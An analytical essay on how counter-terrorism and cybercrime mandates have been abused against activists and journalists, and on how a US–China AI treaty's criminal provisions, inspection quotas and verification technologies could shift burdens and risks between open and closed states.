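A year after receiving a critical evaluation in December 2019, Turkey passed a law whose title concerned the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The law also let the interior minister suspend association staff and board members who faced terrorism charges, which Turkish prosecutors often bring against activists. In Serbia in 2020, the finance ministry's anti-money-laundering office used its powers to ask banks for the records of 37 organisations and 20 individuals, including investigative journalists.

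FATF acknowledged in its *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) that some countries had justified restrictions on non-profits as "FATF compliance" and that some had done so intentionally. Its evaluators had largely left possible abuses out of their reports, even when credible sources had widely reported them.

By November 2021, evaluators had judged only six of 118 jurisdictions fully compliant with Recommendation 8, according to Ní Aoláin. A country could fall short either by ignoring the risk or by burdening every charity, so the other 112 were not necessarily repressive. But with so few countries fully compliant, almost any government can say that it needs tougher rules.

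FATF narrowed the recommendation in 2016 and again in November 2023, 22 years after the first version. The latest version covers only organisations that meet FATF's definition of a non-profit, and it requires countries to assess the risks and keep their measures proportionate (FATF, 2023). FATF's *Mitigating Unintended Consequences* describes new ways for non-profits to inform evaluators, and adds that procedures for dealing with abuse of the standards are still being prepared.

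### Interpol notices

Interpol connects the police forces of 196 countries. At a member's request, it can issue a red notice asking police worldwide to find a wanted person and hold them for possible extradition. Its constitution forbids it to take part in political cases. Resolution 2396 calls on states to connect their border police to Interpol's databases, but does not address notices that governments obtain against dissidents.

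In July 2021 Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer, at Casablanca airport because of a Chinese red notice that accused him of terrorism. Interpol cancelled the notice the following month. A Moroccan court still approved his extradition, and he spent more than three years in detention before he could leave for the United States.

Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer, on an Interpol notice in November 2018. Australia had recognised him as a refugee, so Interpol's rules should have prevented the notice. Interpol withdrew it within days, but Thailand held him until February.

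Interpol does more than FATF to correct abuse, since it reviews requests and has a commission that hears complaints. But in both cases the correction came after the arrest, and the country holding the man could ignore it. A tighter definition of terrorism would not have helped al-Araibi, because Bahrain had convicted him in his absence of an ordinary crime, vandalising a police station. He said he had been playing in a televised match at the time.

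### The cybercrime convention in 2026

The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, after a process that Russia had started. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism,' 'subversion'* (2026) describes how Russia sought a treaty broad enough to cover political offences and got one that covers mainly hacking and fraud.

The convention's rules on sharing electronic evidence are much looser. They cover any "serious crime", which Walker and Oliveira (2024) explain in *The final call* means any crime that can carry four years or more in prison. Each country sets its own penalties. Vietnam, which hosted the signing ceremony in October 2025, punishes spreading propaganda against the state with five to twelve years in prison, and more in serious cases, so the offence qualifies. Human Rights Watch warned in *UN Treaty Signing Highlights Vietnam's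 Curb on Online Dissent* (2025) that the convention would extend surveillance of dissent beyond the borders of repressive states.

Members must also be able to intercept a particular user's internet traffic in real time. Meduza points out that they do not have to store everyone's traffic and can refuse requests that amount to political persecution. The right to refuse would probably protect a Vietnamese blogger in Germany, but it would do little for one in Laos, where the government might willingly help Vietnam.

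Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on 4 December. The United States is not among them. Only three states had ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three opted out of the clause that lets one member take another to the International Court of Justice.

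The members' future conference may not be much of a check either. In January 2026 negotiators failed to agree on what part non-governmental groups should play in it. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that negotiators are still discussing proposals to limit references to the situation in particular countries, which would make it hard to discuss a government's abuse of the convention. In January 2027 a UN meeting will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol, which Propp sees as another chance for Russia to promote state control of information.

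### What governments would have done anyway

Many governments repressed their critics in the name of security long before 2001. India arrested tens of thousands of people under a 1985 anti-terrorism law that it let lapse ten years later. Egypt's state of emergency began in 1981. Ní Aoláin's predecessor Martin Scheinin and a co-author wrote that after 2001 authoritarian governments could for a while escape criticism "simply by renaming political opponents as terrorists".

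The best evidence on this point is data from the group Front Line Defenders on human rights defenders facing charges in 2018. Ní Aoláin cites its finding that 58 per cent of them were charged under security laws, but the breakdown of that figure suggests it is not strong support for blaming the mandates.

| Charge | Share of defenders charged |
|---|---|
| National security or sedition | 17% |
| Defamation, insulting the state or damaging national unity | 17% |
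| Spreading false news, rumours or propaganda | 14% |
| Terrorism, or membership or support of a terrorist group | 9% |
| Cybercrime | 1% |

The UN's counter-terrorism mandates do not require governments to punish sedition, insults or false news. Even if international mandates had caused every terrorism and cybercrime charge, about nine in ten of these defenders would still have faced other charges.

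The mandates seem to produce laws. The Security Council ordered states to pass laws on foreign fighters in September 2014, and at least 47 countries passed such laws between 2013 and 2017. Showing that these laws increased repression is much harder. The share of rapporteurs' letters that concerned civil society hardly changed, at 66 per cent over the whole period from 2005 and 68 per cent in 2017–2018. Mapping Media Freedom, a monitoring project, recorded 10 cases of governments using security laws against journalists in 2014 and 67 in 2018, but that period includes Turkey's crackdown after the failed coup of July 2016, which had its own causes.

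Ní Aoláin calls the shrinking space for civil society "indisputably linked" to the expansion of security measures. A link is likely, but these figures cannot show how much the mandates contributed. Resolution 1373 bound every country on the same day, so there are no countries without the mandate to use as a comparison. Governments also copy restrictive laws from one another, as she notes, and might have done so without any resolution. FATF evaluates countries in different years, so comparing laws on non-profits shortly before and after each evaluation would be a better test.

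FATF itself concluded only that undue targeting of non-profits "may be related in some cases" to governments applying its standards badly. It also judged that banks dropped customers such as charities more because of worries about profit than because of FATF's rules. FATF has an interest in reaching that conclusion, though it also published findings that embarrassed it.

A study by Koo and Murdie (2018), which Ní Aoláin cites, found no evidence that legal restrictions on civil society reduce the number of terrorist attacks in a country. This weakens the usual security justification for the restrictions, but does not show whether governments adopted them cynically or by mistake.

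The mandates probably changed governments' tools more than their choice of targets. A poor country with no system for analysing passenger data would hardly have built one in 2018 without a binding order and foreign help. The mandates also made abuse less risky diplomatically, since a foreign ministry that has demanded a terrorism law is badly placed to complain when another government uses it. FES's *Global Study* (2023), a German foundation's page on the rapporteur's findings, notes that some states have used the UN's reputation to "blue-wash" questionable counter-terrorism measures.

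Democracies misuse these laws too. The FBI kept files on peaceful climate protesters and linked some of them to terrorism investigations. Independent judges can limit this misuse, and Ní Aoláin cites human rights defenders whom courts freed or acquitted in Honduras, India, Kenya, Niger and Tunisia. Citizens are most exposed to a badly drafted mandate where the government controls the courts.

### Criminal law in draft AI treaties

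The reference case would require each government to punish people who hide large clusters or training runs. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and the related draft from If Anyone Builds It go further. They would also ban research that brings superhuman AI substantially closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, including work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to set penalties strong enough to deter this research, and international officials might interview researchers and track where they work.

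The ban has a good purpose, because a limit on chips alone would gradually weaken as methods improved. But its definition is loose enough to cover many ordinary improvements in AI, since they bring more capable systems a little closer.

| Duty | What is loose | Whom a government could charge |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large clusters | Whether connected sites count as one cluster | Owners and managers |
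| Declare large training runs, or get approval for them | Whether several small runs count as one | AI developers and customers of cloud companies |
| Ban dangerous research | How much an improvement has to matter | Academics, students and authors of free software |
| Contain dangerous results | Whether a warning that describes a method spreads it | Whistleblowers and journalists |

Suppose the university researcher who trained a speech-recognition model for a minority language finds a way to train it with half the computing power, and publishes her method. If the government dislikes her work on the language, it could charge her with conducting banned research. It could then tell foreign diplomats that their own governments had demanded the law.

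Such a law could also damage verification. Defectors and exiles helped to expose several hidden weapons programmes in closed states. An engineer who fled abroad and revealed a secret AI project would probably have worked on it, so his government could accuse him of the violation he had reported and ask Interpol for a red notice. If the treaty also barred claims of political motivation in extradition cases, as Resolution 1373 does for alleged terrorists, he might find it harder to avoid extradition and prison.

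Neither draft seems to require governments to report whom they have prosecuted and on what evidence, or to require the inspectorate to look for abuse. If a country reported twenty convictions for banned research, other members might take them as proof of good enforcement. A right of appeal to an international body would help, but the treaty's designers would have to include one.

### How many people a chip rule would touch

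Defenders of an AI treaty can reply that a rule about large chip clusters would affect very few people. Anyone with a phone can break a law against extremist speech, but few people can afford even a small cluster of AI chips. In China, a law on declaring AI data centres would mainly apply to managers at the few hundred organisations that Strider and SCSP traced.

A false charge would also be easier to check, because a prosecutor who accused someone of hiding a cluster would have to say where it was, and inspectors could go and look. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent than the terrorism resolutions. Like them, it requires members to pass criminal laws, but it names many of the chemicals it controls, and there seems to be no well-known case of a government using such a law to silence critics.

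A closed state could still use a chip law against a technology executive who had fallen out with its leaders, but it would rarely need to. In 2020 a Chinese court sentenced Ren Zhiqiang, a retired property executive who had criticised Xi Jinping's handling of the pandemic, to 18 years in prison for corruption.

This reply is persuasive for the reference case if the thresholds are high. It does not cover a ban on research, because a person can break one with a laptop or a published paper. It is weaker for low thresholds on training runs, which would cover work a university department can afford. If better algorithms forced the parties to keep lowering the thresholds, a law that first applied to a few hundred organisations could eventually apply to students.

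## Treaty designs that change who bears the burden

An AI treaty could treat its parties equally by giving each the same number of inspection visits (equal inspection) or the same chance of being caught if it cheats (equal assurance). The two differ whenever one state is easier to observe from outside.

Suppose the parties want to detect 80 per cent of violations. Without inspections, outsiders would notice 60 per cent in an open state and 20 per cent in a closed one. If *u* is the share they notice anyway, inspections must catch a share *i* of the rest, where

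*u* + (1 − *u*)*i* = 0.8.

*i* is 50 per cent for the open state, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and 75 per cent for the closed state, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8.

If each visit catches a tenth of the violations that everything before it missed, the open state needs seven visits a year and the closed state needs fourteen.

| Visits to the open state | Visits to the closed state | Detection in the open state | Detection in the closed state |
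|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 10 | 86% | 72% |
| 14 | 14 | 91% | 82% |
| 7 | 14 | 81% | 82% |

A quota of seven visits per state leaves the closed state under-inspected. Raising it to fourteen fixes that but makes the open state accept seven unnecessary visits.

A closed state would probably reject the unequal quota in the last row. By signing, it would publicly accept that it deserves less trust than its rival, and India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly over a similar distinction. It would also take twice as many visits, even though each may expose more than a visit to an open state, as in the bargaining model. The quota would depend on an estimate of how much foreigners can already see, which the rival has a reason to understate. If American intelligence could detect 40 per cent of Chinese violations instead of 20, eleven visits would be enough, but Washington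 could hardly prove either figure without revealing its sources.

A single rule that produces unequal numbers of inspections might be easier to accept. The American formula in the test-ban talks was such a rule, with one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. An AI treaty could, for example, allow one short-notice visit for every 20,000 chips missing from a country's chip account. The country that outsiders understood less would receive more visits, but it could reduce them by publishing better records. The parties would still have to agree on who does the counting. Daley suggests a jointly governed technical secretariat, which would compare records with chip inventories and request access when they did not match.

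### Inspectors with full access

Negotiators can also change how much each visit reveals. Shih and colleagues, the group of Chinese, American and European researchers, divide verification into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Other proposals fit these labels fairly well, since they rely on human observers, on calculations that prove a claim, or on equipment installed in data centres.

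Oversight could start soonest and would expose the most information. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving inspectors read-only access to a laboratory's internal logs and communications. The inspectors would work beside the staff and question them, and might use AI agents to search the company's data for violations.

This would make cheating at a declared laboratory very difficult. But an American laboratory with the best training methods would reveal them to a competitor, and its lawyers would probably object well before inspections began. A Chinese laboratory might have less technology to lose, but its messages could reveal dealings with Party officials and the army. If the host government received copies of whatever the inspectors read, it would also have a searchable archive of engineers' conversations.

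### Proof without disclosure

Harack and colleagues want to replace most of this access with narrow-purpose hardware and a jointly checked data centre, for example when a laboratory has to show that a training run stayed below a treaty limit.

1. Devices in its data centre's network record a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the data passing through. The string does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if someone altered them.
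2. The laboratory later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Software there confirms that the data match the commitment, then tests whether the run obeyed the rule.
4. The other side receives the result of the test and nothing else.

The tests can stay secret too, so the laboratory cannot prepare for them. Harack and colleagues think a neutral third country would be one of the best locations. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building.

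A version of this scheme could use the security functions already built into recent AI chips. Adding new functions would take several years. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust Nvidia and the United States would have to trust Huawei. Separate network devices avoid this problem because older factories can make them, perhaps under joint supervision. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might design and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work.

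The scheme would most help the country with the more valuable training methods, which for now is probably the United States. Its laboratories could prove compliance without a code review. China would also gain, because fewer foreigners would need to question its engineers. But both sides would have to inspect the hardware in every relevant data centre before relying on it, and then monitor it continuously, so a government that fears having foreigners in its buildings would still have to let them in.

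Armed forces also object that a list of their chips' locations could be used as a list of targets. Harack and colleagues suggest researching data centres built in containers, which the other side could inspect before the owner moved them to an undisclosed location. This would protect American and Chinese forces about equally.

The neutral data centre could also discourage countries from leaving the treaty. If each country kept some of its own AI chips there, it would lose them by withdrawing. That would partly offset how easily a closed state can expel inspectors, and would be an equal deterrent to an American president considering withdrawal.

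A treaty could have inspectors check companies directly or check the national regulators that supervise them. Harack and colleagues expect inspected states to prefer checks on regulators, which keep secrets at home, and the states checking them to prefer direct checks, which are more reliable. Checking regulators would bring back much of the difference between open and closed societies, because an American regulator that lied to foreigners would be more likely to be exposed at home than a regulator in a closed society.

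### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six methods that could each, if fully developed, give separate evidence of compliance. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, network taps that copy the data moving between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The sensors would show whether the declared work accounts for all the computation a cluster has done. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

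A technical device should work about as well in China as in the United States, provided nobody tampers with it. Methods that depend on people probably work less well where an informant risks prison or death. Suppose that each of the three human methods detects 30 per cent of violations in an open state and 10 per cent in a closed one, while each technical method detects 50 per cent in both. If all the methods are independent, together they detect the following shares of violations at declared sites.

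| Methods in use | Open state | Closed state |
|---|---|---|
| Three human methods | 66% | 27% |
| All six | 96% | 91% |

The technical methods reduce the gap from 39 percentage points to 5, but only the human methods are ready. According to the report, states could probably get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend on the human methods, which favour the closed state, and the open state would have good reason to demand more inspections in the meantime.

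### What exists and what has been tested

The most mature technology is confidential computing, which lets a chip process data that the other party to a check cannot see. Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips support it. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them without revealing that data to each other. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today.

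The participants in that test were not trying to steal from each other. Harack advises against relying on current confidential computing to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise finds that the technology works today for less sensitive calculations on a limited scale, but that highly sensitive ones will need serious investment in data centre security.

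Tests of network monitoring are smaller. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The system taps the rack's network and repeats some of its calculations to see whether they match what the operator declared. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing similar methods on racks of H100s. In Lucid's tests, a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a good way to test equipment that rivals will try to defeat, although a few racks are much smaller than a campus with 100,000 chips.

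*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the time and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work produced that traffic. Neither side would need to trust a processor made by the other, which is useful when one side uses Nvidia chips and the other uses Huawei chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) aims for equipment that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres, but it is a working paper that invites challenges to its assumptions from other researchers.

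| Method | Progress by late 2026 | What the host would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with access to logs and staff | Could start now | Nearly everything at the site |
| Confidential computing on existing chips | Tested between cooperating organisations | Little, unless someone breaks the chip's security |
| Network taps and repeated calculations | Pilots on a few racks | The building and its equipment, but little about the models |
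| Neutral data centre | A design, with security problems still unsolved | The results of agreed tests |
| New functions inside AI chips | Several years away | Possibly the chip's design |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. The history of nuclear arms control is a reason for caution about proving compliance without disclosing secrets. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that American–Soviet treaties concentrated on missiles and bombers, partly because nobody had a good way to verify a warhead without revealing its design. Researchers are still working on one. Cryptography suits computer data better than it suits warheads, but a failure would be harder to repair because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes,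 anyone who gets access to a model's weights can copy and distribute them.

Such designs have drawn some interest on the Chinese side. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is one scholar's view, and neither it nor the paper by Shih and colleagues commits Beijing to anything. But Dong favours the kind of verification that would also expose American laboratories least. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and joint tests of network equipment would be a modest place to start.

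### Better analysis can reveal more secrets

Daley warns that progress in analysis will not simply make verification less intrusive, because software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run in a set of records is also better at extracting secrets from them.

If a data centre sent its rival one signed message a day, stating only whether a declared training run was in progress, the rival would know after a year when every such run began and ended. By comparing these dates with product releases, it could work out how long the laboratory takes to turn a trained model into a product. Monthly messages would reveal less, but 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed can complete 10^26 FLOP in 23 days, so a forbidden run could fit between two messages.

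The rival can also combine the messages with other evidence, such as satellite images, job adverts and published research. A given message would probably reveal more about an American laboratory than a Chinese one, because there is more public information to combine it with. A message from a Chinese site would be harder to interpret, but foreigners might learn something from it that they could not learn any other way. A government cannot judge the risk from today's software alone, because its rival can store the messages and analyse them again later with better AI.

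Daley expects a feedback loop in which a government that fears such inferences hands over less data, leaving its rival less certain about compliance. The rival's domestic critics then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. This would be especially damaging to a treaty with a closed state, where uncertainty is high from the start.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The parties should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Before a device is installed, a technical body would test how much information it leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he regards the approach's effectiveness against a hostile state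 as conjecture.

The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size. Better analysis also helps the inspected side, which can search its own messages for leaks before sending them. If a device reports very little, even excellent software may find nothing useful in its output. The danger is greatest for detailed logs and company communications, so Daley's warning is a stronger objection to full-access oversight than to narrow devices.

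### Remedies for misuse and their price

None of these technical designs stops a host government from using a treaty against its own people. Negotiators could add legal protections, but each one might lead fewer states to take part.

The simplest remedy is to monitor less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would limit checks to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The university researcher who rents 64 chips would not appear in any treaty record. But such a limit, like any high threshold, may be hard to keep.

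**Limits on data sharing** would also have fairly little downside, since governments that joined only to check on one another would lose nothing they needed. The treaty could forbid the inspectorate to give any government the names of customers or employees, and forbid national authorities to pass monitoring records to the police. The rule for the inspectorate is enforceable because the inspectorate controls its own files. The rule for national authorities is much weaker because inspectors could not tell whether a secret police force had received a copy, so it would be safer if the national authority never had the names.

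**A right of appeal** would matter most to people accused by a government of breaking the treaty. If prosecutors charged the researcher with banned AI research, an international panel could rule on whether the treaty covered her work. The inspectorate could give evidence about the size of her training run. The panel could not free her, but its ruling would make it harder for the government to claim it was only meeting an international obligation. Relatives and foreign lawyers would need the right to file for her, because a prisoner may be unable to.

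Governments have been reluctant to accept outside judgement, both in past arms-control agreements and in the UN cybercrime convention. China would probably refuse a panel with power over its criminal trials but might accept one that could only interpret the treaty's technical terms. Such a panel would still help the researcher a little.

**Human-rights conditions** could have the most serious drawbacks. If only countries with independent courts could join, China would be excluded, and a treaty meant to restrain the United States and China would lose its purpose. The parties could instead attach conditions to benefits such as monitoring equipment, training for officials or easier access to chips. This would give them some influence over a Gulf monarchy that wanted American chips, but much less over China, which makes its own. A state that disliked the conditions could stay out and offer its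 data centres to companies trying to avoid the treaty. The conditions would also lose credibility if the United States enforced them against rivals but not friends.

**Suspending the equipment** after proven misuse would also stop the monitoring that the treaty relies on. A government planning a secret training run might misuse the data on purpose to get the monitors switched off. One solution is to switch off the AI chips too. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which operators shut down hardware that inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors then confirm that it stays off. Shutting down the chips after misuse would punish the government without creating an opportunity to cheat, but it would also cut off hospitals and companies that used the same chips.

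Whoever held such a power could abuse it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action, but if China and the United States both had to agree, neither would be likely to approve a shutdown of its own data centres. A milder penalty would be to take away the host's key to the monitoring data while the sensors kept running. That would work only if the host had no other copy of the data, so negotiators would have to settle who holds the data before the equipment is installed.

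### Undeclared sites

The technical designs check only what happens in data centres that inspectors know about. A network tap records traffic only where someone has installed it, and a neutral data centre can test only the data that governments bring to it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly excludes undeclared computing.

In the example with six methods, the three technical ones would detect nothing at a secret site, which is the violation that matters most. The chance of detection would fall back to 66 per cent in the open state and 27 per cent in the closed one, restoring the full difference between the two societies.

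Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous models come to need fewer chips. They cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. They could not rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s if a government actively concealed it.

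The parties would need intelligence and challenge inspections for chips made before factory tracking began. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) models these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also warns that research is harder to find than a large cluster because it needs relatively few chips.

Better technology would therefore ease the burden on the two sides unequally. It could remove most of the need for code reviews, which threaten the leading American laboratories, but it would do much less to remove the need for surprise visits to military bases and other secret sites. Both governments would dislike those visits, but a closed state would probably face more of them, because outsiders could rule out fewer suspicious buildings without going inside.
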